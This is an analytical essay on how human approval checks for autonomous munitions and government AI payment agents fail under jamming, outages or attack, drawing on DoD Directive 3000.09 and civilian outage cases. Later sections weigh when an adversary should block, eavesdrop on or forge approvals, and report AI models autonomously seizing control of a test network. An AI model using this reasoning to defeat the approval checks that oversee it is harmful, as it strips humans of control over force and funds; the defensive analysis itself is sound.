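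A retail system gives a rough idea of how quickly authority can be reduced and restored. *GATE-DT* (2026) describes software that limits what automated shop and warehouse systems may do when their data appears unreliable. In tests, the software reduced their authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a disruption and restored it 56 to 118 seconds after the disruption ended. In the hardest scenario, it held up 4.1 percent of legitimate actions. A shop can tolerate that, but the tests did not include an attacker who kept causing disruptions to prolong the holds.

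Recovery also depends on the jamming eventually ending. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) describes an agent that halts when it cannot establish its authority and then keeps trying to re-establish it. The paper proves that the agent will eventually resume if it can eventually observe what it needs again, but in a war the enemy can prevent this by continuing to jam.

### What American policy requires

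In 2012, the US Department of Defense's original Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an unmanned platform, designers had to ensure that it would not select and attack new targets when communications failed. It could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen.

The 2023 version of the directive no longer contains that sentence. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change", which seems mostly fair on this point. The Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A munition designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous in that mode, and senior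 officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 rule also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside it. The new version is less clear, because a designer now has to work out the answer from several definitions.

Those definitions affect how broad a loaded order can be. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of target or a model of tank does not qualify. If headquarters orders the munition to attack any armored vehicle it finds in the marked square, the munition selects the target, so the directive's rules for autonomous weapons apply.

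DoD Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version added a geographic limit. A weapon that cannot meet these limits must stop or get further input from an operator. A munition with no link cannot get that input, so it must stop once it reaches either limit. But under the directive, stopping is not always the better choice. Its definition of failure lists jamming and degraded communications as causes, and states that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

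The rules for defensive weapons are harder to apply when the link is lost. An operator-supervised weapon, such as a gun that selects incoming missiles by itself, must let its operators step in and end an engagement, even during a failure. Since failure includes degraded communications, the operators would need some way to stop a weapon that cannot receive their commands. A sailor beside a ship's gun can cut its power, but nobody can do that for a distant drone. An expiry time built into the drone's permission is about the closest substitute.

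The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that it requires human judgment but not a human "in the loop". Someone must assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that they are expected to be useful where communications are poor or blocked. A commander who launches the munition with a carefully limited order may therefore have exercised enough judgment even if the link fails a minute later.

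The rules may soon change. The June 2026 White House memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for an updated directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may be secret. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Headquarters cannot monitor or correct a munition it cannot reach, so the updated directive will have to explain how limits set before launch can meet that requirement.

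Congress is also drafting rules for autonomous weapons. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill. It would require human supervision of these weapons, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also write the review process in the Pentagon's directive into law and create a record of failures and near misses. Jamming takes away manual control, so to be useful, the rule would have to cover weapons that have lost their link. The House committee's shorter bill would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. In the summer, the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's language.

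Better wording will help only if weapons programs follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which Congress's watchdog agency found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

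## Could the same attack paralyse a civilian government?

Unlike a jammed munition, a ministry that loses its means of approval can go back to paper. Several governments have lost the systems that prove who people are, what they own or what an official has signed. Some services stopped for days, weeks or months, but the rest of the state kept working, partly because officials could still do much of the work by hand. The people using these systems were mostly citizens, notaries and clerks, so these cases are evidence about the infrastructure that AI agents would need and only indirectly about the agents.

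| Case | Cause | What stopped or came close to stopping | How long | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2011 | An intruder issued false certificates | Government websites and data exchange | The government sought a delay to avoid a stoppage | Replacement certificates |
| Estonia, 2017 | A flaw in card chips | Electronic functions of 760,000 identity cards | Until each holder renewed | A software update |
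| Ukraine, 2024 | A cyberattack | The justice ministry's registers | Up to a month or slightly more | Restoration in stages |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A faulty policy entry | New requests to many services | Nearly three hours in the worst region | Switching off the faulty code |
| South Korea, September 2025 | A battery fire | 709 government systems | Up to about three months | Restoration, partly at another site |

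### Cancelling credentials that still worked

The Dutch government relied on certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, for its public websites and for exchanging data between agencies. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the company and issued false certificates, which would let their holder impersonate someone else's website. The reported number grew from several dozen to more than 500, including some in the names of the CIA and Britain's MI6, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, said that visitors to government websites could not be sure they had reached the right site.

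According to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, a change on 1 September to the server that answered live certificate checks effectively revoked all the remaining false certificates. But Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to distrust everything DigiNotar had issued, which threatened every government office that had a genuine certificate from the company.

The government dropped DigiNotar at a late-night press conference on Friday 2 September, and the next day the company's board appointed a director who acted for the Dutch state. But when Microsoft extended its block to the certificates that the government used, the government asked for a delay. Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat* reports that it wanted to give organizations and businesses time to replace their certificates. The government was in effect asking Microsoft to fail open for a while, since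 computers without the update would keep accepting certificates that the government had already dropped.

The government was also ready to relax some duties that depended on the certificates. According to a summary by Frantzen, a security analyst, an official letter suggested leniency where the loss of trust caused problems, for example with filing tax information on time. A ministry can often relax such duties because it sets many of its own deadlines, but an army under attack cannot.

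Estonia had to cancel working credentials in 2017, although no attacker was involved. People there use a private key on their identity card's chip to log in to public services and sign documents. On 30 August, researchers warned the country's Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the chips of cards issued since October 2014. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), someone with a card's public key and enough expensive computing power could in theory have calculated the private key. The munition's signature check also depends on nobody being able to calculate a private key from a public one.

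The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. Revoking them all at once would have disrupted health systems, tax services, financial transactions and the government's exchange of documents, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts involved in the crisis. Estonia therefore left the cards working for 65 days while engineers wrote an update that moved the chips to a different kind of cryptography. The engineers had to hurry because the researchers planned to publish the details on 30 October. The update came out on 25 October, and on 3 November the police, who issue the cards, suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards.

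Nobody broke the encryption of any Estonian card, but researchers gave Estonia two months' warning before publishing the flaw. An enemy who found such a flaw first could publish it on the morning of an invasion, and the state would have to decide immediately whether to suspend the cards or keep using them while they were insecure.

Holders could renew their cards from home, so the state did not have to replace most of them. A month after the suspension, about 43 percent had renewed. Many of the others had no urgent need to, since almost 100,000 affected people had never used the electronic services. One expert put the number of people "whose life depends on it" at 150,000 to 200,000. But people who rarely used the services also rushed to the police service points and got in the way of those who needed a working card for their jobs.

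The government did not know which of its services depended on the cards. In an exercise earlier in 2017, only one institution had reported any dependency, and it was mild. One interviewee recalled that when officials asked during the crisis what would happen if every card were revoked, "panic started – everyone had dependencies." Some vital services had no other way for people to log in. The flaw did not affect Mobile-ID, a phone-based alternative, but new users needed a valid card to activate it. By early December it had gained only 26,000 users.

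### Losing the servers and the records

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement to guard against fire. The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025) reports that the fire lasted 22 hours and took 647 systems offline. The fire directly affected only 96 of them, and operators had switched off the other 551 as a precaution.

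By the following Monday evening, staff had restored about 11 percent of the systems. Twenty of the 36 services that the government considered essential were running again by then, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709 and announced on 30 December that all of them were working again.

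Recovery was slow partly because few systems had a duplicate server ready to take over. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) puts the share at 4.3 percent. Other systems had only copies of their data, which are of little use without a server to run the system. G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, had no backup at all.

The failure stopped a government building in Seoul from accepting mobile entry passes. Three days after the fire, banks still had trouble with identity verification, remote account opening and loan screening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Resident Registration Cards Still Unusable" Concerns Grow Over Prolonged Disruptions*. Immigration officers checked and entered visitors' addresses by hand, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). Some people claimed that phone companies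 were opening accounts without proper identity checks, which would have been a case of failing open. The government and the phone companies strongly denied this, according to Mobile ID World's *South Korea Denies ID Verification Lapses Following National Database Fire*.

The fire disabled On-nara, the system that ministry officials use to write, approve and send documents. Officials went back to handwritten approvals and delivered papers in person. In The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems*, one official described collecting signatures from the drafter, the reviewer and the final approver, and then not knowing the recipient's fax number. Others searched the temporary folders on their own computers for copies of lost files. One ministry had to restart work on a set of enforcement rules because the materials had disappeared.

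South Korea's disease control agency coped better. It took reports of the most urgent diseases by telephone and within a day set up commercial online forms for most of the others. For the diseases the agency later compared, the forms recorded 3,913 cases, and the official system eventually held 4,098. The forms worked because local health officers already knew which diseases to report and what details to include.

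On 19 December 2024, hackers attacked the state databases managed by Ukraine's justice ministry. These roughly 60 registers record births, marriages, companies, property and wills, among other things. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU Cyber Security Department* attributes the attack to a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The next day, Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reported that, according to the justice minister, all the registers had stopped working for security reasons.

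Without the property register, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate, according to *Ukraine* (2025), a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Registry offices recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper. The attack also prevented parents of three children from using the government's app to apply for a deferral from military service, according to Volokita's *Ukraine restores marriage registers, improves mobilisation deferral after Russian large-scale cyberattack* (2025). The Register of Damage for Ukraine, an international body in The Hague, had to stop accepting new claims for war damage because the evidence was in the Ukrainian databases. It could still process the claims it already had, according to its statement *Register's Claims Data Unaffected by Recent Cyberattack in Ukraine* (2024).

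The ministry restored the registers in stages, beginning with those for powers of attorney, wills and inheritance. Anything notaries had done during the outage was to be entered in the registers within five business days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. The civil register followed on 4 January. On 20 January the ministry announced that all the critical registers were working, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*, although notaries had to wait a few more days for access to the property register. The hackers had claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backups in Poland, but the recovery means that either the claim was untrue or Ukraine had other copies.

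In both countries, the defenders' precautions caused part of the stoppage. In South Korea, operators themselves switched off 85 percent of the systems in the first count. Shutting systems down was probably sensible, because a server without cooling may burn out and an intruder may fill a register with false entries. But an enemy who can damage a few systems may be able to rely on the defender to switch off many more.

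### What Google decided after its policy check crashed

Of these cases, the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 comes closest to the failure of a decision point. Google had installed the faulty code two weeks before the blank policy entry triggered it. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40.

Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions because the restarting copies of the service all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. A ministry's agents could similarly overload a newly repaired decision point if they all resubmitted their waiting requests together. The usual remedy is to make each agent wait for a random time that grows with every failed attempt.

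Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers had no signal that anything was wrong because their monitoring tools had also failed. Resources already running were not directly affected, as BTW Media notes, but new requests failed across many products, including the one that manages identities and access.

In the incident report that Ventrata reposted, Google promised to divide the service into separate parts that fail open. The check that crashed was for quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer can use. Failing open there seems reasonable, since the likely result is some excess use. But the same service also checks that requests are authorized, and Google did not specify whether that check would fail open too. If it did, an attacker who could crash it might gain access to customers' data.

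The payments gateway could not safely copy even the quota part of this decision. Its equivalent of a quota is a daily spending limit, which caps how much a thief or a malfunctioning agent can take. If the limit failed open, an attacker who crashed the check could empty the relief fund. The gateway would do better to store the last known limit locally and keep applying it.

### Which case comes closest to a wartime attack?

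Spies usually want a system to keep working. Hackers used officials' certificates to get into On-nara and read its data from September 2022 to July 2025, according to Daum's *E-government holes*, an editorial. South Korean civil servants kept using the system throughout. Espionage of this kind leads to a denial of service mainly when the victim discovers it and has to cancel the stolen credentials. The attack on DigiNotar may be an example. The press speculated that the Iranian government was responsible, but a hacker who called himself Comodohacker claimed to have attacked the company to punish the Dutch government.

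Accidents are also a poor guide because nobody tries to prolong them. Google's engineers did not have to worry that someone would insert a second faulty policy while they were removing the first. The same was true on 20 October 2026, when a power failure at a London data center disrupted Google's services there for about six hours, according to Google Cloud, although the authorization checks did not fail in that case.

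The attack on Ukraine's registers is the best evidence of how long a state at war may need to recover, but the closest match for the payments agent is an earlier attack on Ukraine's Treasury. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six GRU officers alleges that on 6 December 2016, while Ukraine was preparing end-of-year pension payments and the next year's budget, destructive software disconnected the Treasury's regional offices from its automated payment system. This blocked about 150,000 electronic transactions. These are prosecutors' charges, not a court's findings, but they are unusually detailed.

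The attackers had been inside the Treasury's network since about October, after a system administrator opened an infected spreadsheet. They then used a dedicated connection between the Treasury and the finance ministry to get into the ministry's network. The software could start destroying files at a set date and time, or after a chosen number of minutes. An enemy with the same access to the flood ministry could therefore wait until a flood to destroy its files.

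The Treasury attack still differs from an attack on an approval check. It wrecked the computers that carry out payments, whereas the payments agent could stop because no approval arrived, even if every computer involved was working. An attack on the approval check might be easier to repair. If the ministry's payment computers are intact and its records are sound, it needs only another trustworthy way to approve payments.

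### What would the payments agent fall back on?

The Dutch, Estonian, Ukrainian and South Korean governments all had staff who had recently done the work that the failed systems supported. A ministry that has given the work to AI agents may have far fewer such staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood produces 200,000 claims and that a clerk can settle 40 a day. The 500 clerks the ministry once had would have finished in 10 working days, but if it has kept only 50, they will need 100. In an outage of 32 days, about as long as Ukraine's, those 50 would settle roughly a third of the claims, even if they worked every day.

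The real loss could be greater, because people forget how to do work they only supervise. The clerks may know how to handle the unusual claims the agent passes to them but not the routine ones. Small practical details also get lost, such as the fax number the South Korean official needed. The bank may no longer have anyone's signature on file, and the rules for assessing a claim may exist only in the agent's instructions, on a server that is down.

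How much the ministry can still do depends on which part has failed. If only the approval server is down, the agent can keep reading claims and drawing up batches. It could print each batch for an official to sign, and the bank could pay from the signed list. The bank and the auditors would have to agree to this beforehand. Each payment would also need a fixed ID number, so that the gateway did not repeat it once the server was back.

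If the population register is down, neither clerks nor agents can confirm that a claimant exists or lives in the flooded area. A copy of the register made before the flood would solve most of this. With that copy, the ministry could pay each of 200,000 listed households a fixed $500 and settle the rest later. It could lose at most $100 million, however many false claims arrived, because a thief could impersonate a listed household but could not add one to the list.

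The agent might also be unavailable, because of an attack or because its supplier has withdrawn the model. To make up for the clerks it no longer has, the ministry could keep a model with downloadable weights on computers in its own offices, disconnected from the failed network, and have it draft a decision on each claim. If 50 officials spent one minute checking each draft, they could get through 24,000 claims in an eight-hour day and finish all 200,000 in a little over eight days, faster than the original 500 clerks. However, a minute is enough to catch a missing document but probably not a careful fraud, and officials who approve 480 drafts a day are likely to stop reading them.

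None of these arrangements is expensive compared with employing 450 more clerks, but they have to be in place and tested before an outage. Estonia's 2017 exercise suggests that asking offices what they depend on is not enough. A better test would be to switch off the approval server on an ordinary working day and check whether payments still go out. The ministry would have to accept some late payments that day, and it should repeat the test whenever it gives the agents a new task or lets experienced clerks go.

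## Would an adversary gain by attacking the check?

If weapons cannot fire without approval, an enemy might win a battle by attacking the approval system and leaving the weapons alone. The check would then be a decisive weakness, but only if four premises are all true:

1. The force cannot do what matters without the check.
2. The enemy can deny the check for long enough.
3. No cheaper attack has the same effect.
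4. The attacker can accept the consequences.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an independent 70 percent chance should give the whole argument only about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). But the premises are partly linked. For example, an army that runs everything through one server can do less without the check, and its enemy also has less to attack.

### What can the force do without the check?

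Before a war starts, the defender can make itself less dependent on the check. It can load orders before takeoff, let a defensive gun keep operating on its own, or give officers authority in advance.

In an invented example, an island has to sink 30 landing ships to stop an invasion. It has 100 munitions that need live approval and 40 missiles whose crews already have their orders, and each weapon has an even chance of sinking a ship. The missiles alone would sink about 20 ships, so an attack on the check could decide the invasion. Eighty missiles would sink about 40, and the invasion would fail even if none of the munitions could fire. The attacker has to guess how many weapons can act without approval, because armies keep this secret.

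Even if a weapon needs approval, the check may make it only slightly more vulnerable. Modern forces already depend on links, satellites and headquarters to find targets and receive orders. CNAS's *More than Half the Battle* (2021), a report from a Washington research group, argues that precision weapons give an advantage only to a force that can gather the information they need. A jammer that blocks a signed order would also block an unsigned one. Similarly, Rose and colleagues describe the risk of an attacker cutting off a branch office as "not unique" to zero trust designs, because an attacker can also cut off an office that uses an older remote-access system.

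This objection is right about most drones flying today. If a human flies the drone by radio and it crashes when the link drops, sending the approval over the same link makes it hardly any more vulnerable. The objection is much less convincing for a weapon that could otherwise work alone. Suppose a link works 90 percent of the time during a battle and the approval server works 99 percent of the time. Requiring approval would reduce the time a drone is usable from 90 percent to about 89 percent if it needs the link anyway, but from 100 percent to about 89 percent if it can navigate and recognize tanks by itself. As drones become more autonomous, live approval may become the main reason they still need a link, so the check will create a larger weakness in more capable weapons.

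A shared key or server also adds a weakness, because it lets one attack reach units that are far apart. To jam a thousand munitions along a front, an enemy needs jammers all along it. But if every munition relies on the same key, a convincing bluff that the key has leaked could stop them all, including those with perfect radio reception. Regional keys would limit the damage, though NSA's limits on sharing keys in Vietnam inadvertently prevented units from talking to each other.

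### Can an enemy deny the check for long enough?

How long an outage must last to help an attacker depends on the attacker's plan. An attacker firing a missile at a ship needs to disable the ship's defensive gun for only seconds, while one landing an army may need days. The effects of earlier outages have varied widely in duration. Google's faulty policy entry disrupted its worst-hit region for less than three hours, but Amazon still could not recover some data six months after drones hit its data centers.

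*Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for the American research organization RAND, draws on Chinese textbooks, articles and official papers to describe Chinese military writers' theory of how to paralyze an opponent. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), studied the US-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 and concluded that a country can win without annihilating the enemy's troops. It can instead disable the "operational system" that connects the enemy's headquarters, sensors and weapons, until the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist".

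Engstrom finds four kinds of target in this literature, roughly in order of importance. Planners would attack the flow of information, above all the data links to command; essential functions such as command and reconnaissance; the physical sites that perform those functions; and the timing of the enemy's cycle of finding a target, striking it and assessing the result. Before choosing targets, they would look for "bottlenecks" whose loss would most affect the whole system. An approval server that every munition needs would be an obvious bottleneck, and slowing its responses would disrupt the timing of that cycle even if the server never went down. However, the list covers military networks in general and was not written specifically about AI approvals.

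More recent American accounts describe much the same doctrine. In *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), the US Army's training command, TRADOC, expects Chinese forces to attack command systems first, with missiles, jamming and cyberattacks, and then high-tech weapons, support systems and morale. Wuthnow's slides for the US National Defense University repeat the theory and add a related idea the PLA is developing, "multi-domain integrated joint ops". Kania (2025) warns that China could exploit weaknesses in American and NATO systems while relying on its own highly resilient command systems.

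These works are good evidence of the PLA's aims but weaker evidence of its capabilities. Engstrom warned that many of the capabilities in the literature were aspirational and that Chinese theorists were still debating the details. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so it has not tested the doctrine against an enemy who repairs the damage and changes plans.

There is better evidence that China has prepared access in advance. In February 2024, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations and kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, noting that their choice of targets did not look like ordinary spying. China denies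 the accusation.

Military approval servers should be on separate, better protected networks, but they may still depend on civilian electricity and telephone lines. An intruder who has prepared for years can attack several of these at once, at a time that suits the invasion. But the intruder cannot be sure the access will still work that day, since defenders may have found it or replaced the equipment. Volt Typhoon has not used its access for a large disruption, so its record doesn't show how long one would last.

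AI models have made it much easier to break into computer networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

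*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If its true success rate under these conditions were below 78 percent, it would have had at most about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

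*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes left less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum because better tools, bigger budgets or human help could improve it.

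An intruder with the control these models gained could probably switch off a decision point running on the same Windows network. That control would not by itself give the intruder a signing key stored in separate hardware. The test also ended once the model had control, so it does not show how long an intruder could keep a server down while defenders tried to restore it. The low price lets an adversary try many networks at once, which makes it more likely that one attack reaches both the main server and its backups. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first, but they have to fix what they find, and approving a repair to a military system may take months.

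### Would a cheaper attack do the same?

An enemy who can jam the whole front has little reason to attack the check separately. Jamming blocks approvals and also hides targets, delays reports and isolates headquarters. Destroying a satellite that carries all this traffic does the same. Attacking the check is worth the effort mainly when the weapons could otherwise fight on their own, or when one key or server controls far more units than the enemy could jam.

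The cost of an outage also depends on how long the enemy needs it to last. Suppose that shooting down a force's 1,000 munitions would cost $50 million, and that causing a six-hour outage of their approval server would cost $5 million. For a six-hour raid, the outage would cost a tenth as much. An invasion that needs three days of protection would require twelve outages, at a total of $60 million, while the munitions would only have to be destroyed once. The later outages would also be harder to cause because the defender would be expecting them.

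Engstrom's account suggests why the PLA might still prefer to attack information. Destroying an enemy system's physical sites could require many successful precision strikes across a broad battlefield, whereas cutting a few important links might isolate many sites at once. A defender can reduce that advantage by spreading approvals over several servers and links, but would then have more places to protect.

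### Blocking, listening and forging

An attacker who has already broken into the approval system may gain more by spying on it than by switching it off. Signing an order does not hide its contents, so anyone who can read the orders learns which targets a force will strike and when. Even if the traffic is encrypted, a sudden rise in approval requests may mean that an attack is near. Rose and colleagues warn that stored access rules can also show an intruder which accounts are most worth stealing.

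An adversary can do as much damage by eavesdropping as by blocking. In Vietnam, the Americans kept losing reconnaissance drones because their flight plans leaked. Blocking the flights would have warned them that something was wrong.

A rough calculation shows when the attacker should switch from listening to blocking. Suppose the information is worth 1 unit a day and the defender has a 2 percent chance of finding the attacker on any given day. The attacker can expect about 50 more days of access, worth about 50 units. If blocking exposes the attacker and the defender restores the check in two days, blocking is the better choice only if it is worth more than 25 units a day. Stopping the munitions is worth almost nothing to the attacker on an ordinary day in peacetime, but it may be worth hundreds of units on the morning of an invasion. The attack on Viasat's modems, about an hour before Russian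 troops crossed the border, fits this pattern. Because an attacker may wait for such a moment, a long period without outages is poor evidence that nobody has broken in.

Forging offers the largest gain, because it lets the attacker use the defender's force. Rose and colleagues note that a compromised policy administrator could open resources that the rules should keep closed. At the ministry, an intruder could pay the relief fund into their own accounts. With headquarters' private key, an enemy could send munitions against the troops who launched them. A forged order to hold fire would be less dramatic and harder to detect, and would stop the force without any sign of jamming.

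Good security makes forgery difficult. Protected hardware can keep the key from an intruder who controls the server, and a log of signed orders can expose a forgery soon after its first use. Rose and colleagues expect a decision point that considers past behavior to detect unusual use of a stolen credential. But these defenses do much less against blocking, and requiring several signatures makes blocking easier. A defender who makes forgery nearly impossible may therefore leave blocking as the attacker's best remaining option.

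### Could the attacker accept the consequences?

An attack on a military approval system could frighten a nuclear state into using nuclear weapons. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines the danger created by satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American AEHF satellites, for example, carry protected messages for troops in the field as well as for nuclear command. If an enemy jammed one only to stop approvals from reaching loitering munitions, the United States would lose a link that it might need to order nuclear retaliation, and it could not tell why the enemy had done it.

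Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear war, two of which are crisis instability and "misinterpreted warning". In crisis instability, a government fears it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first. In misinterpreted warning, a government mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear strike. For example, Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that Russia might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through defenses in Europe, but to Washington this would look like preparation for nuclear war.

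In the last mechanism, which Acton calls the "damage-limitation window", a government may correctly believe that the attack is conventional but still worry that it is losing the warning and communications it would need to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It may then take drastic action while those systems still work. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) considers how this risk could develop as attacks on shared command systems become part of conventional war.

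There are several reasons to think the danger is smaller. The simplest is that an army can keep its approval server and links separate from nuclear command, so an attacker who used a stolen password to stop the munitions would not touch any nuclear system. But separation costs more, the attacker may not know which links are separate, and malicious software could spread from one network to the other.

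States already placed nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War (Peczeli and Bahney 2021). The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a large conventional war against each other, so their record is little evidence of what would happen if one began attacking the other's satellites. In *Entanglement and Inadvertent Escalation*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) link the growing attention to such theories partly to renewed competition between great powers, which makes such a war easier to imagine.

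A more serious reply is that a government that fires nuclear weapons because of an ambiguous outage invites its own destruction, so it has a strong reason to wait for better evidence. Hidden submarines make waiting safer. The false alarm of November 1961 supports both sides. Strategic Air Command treated the silence as a possible attack, as Acton's theory would suggest, but took only a step it could reverse. In a real war, the enemy might also have silenced the aircraft whose radio report cleared up the mistake.

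The risk of nuclear escalation could also protect the check, because an attacker who fears it may leave shared satellites alone. A defender might deliberately send approvals over them for that reason. This would work only if the attacker knew about the sharing and cared about the risk. A government that expected to lose the war, and perhaps power, might attack anyway.

Nuclear escalation seems unlikely after most attacks on an approval server, particularly if the server handles only conventional weapons in one region. It is more plausible after a broad attack on satellites and national headquarters, which is also the attack most likely to stop a whole force. An attacker can reduce the risk by choosing narrower targets, but then more of the defender's weapons will probably keep working.

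Other consequences could deter an attacker even if neither side has nuclear weapons. The defender may attack the attacker's own approval system in return, and Wuthnow's summary of Chinese doctrine includes the condition that one's own system keeps functioning. The attacker may also need the defender's links later to make a ceasefire hold, as the United States and Israel found in Iran. A defender that loses a battle because its check was blocked may let its weapons carry on without approval in the next one, so the attacker would face the same weapons with fewer restraints.
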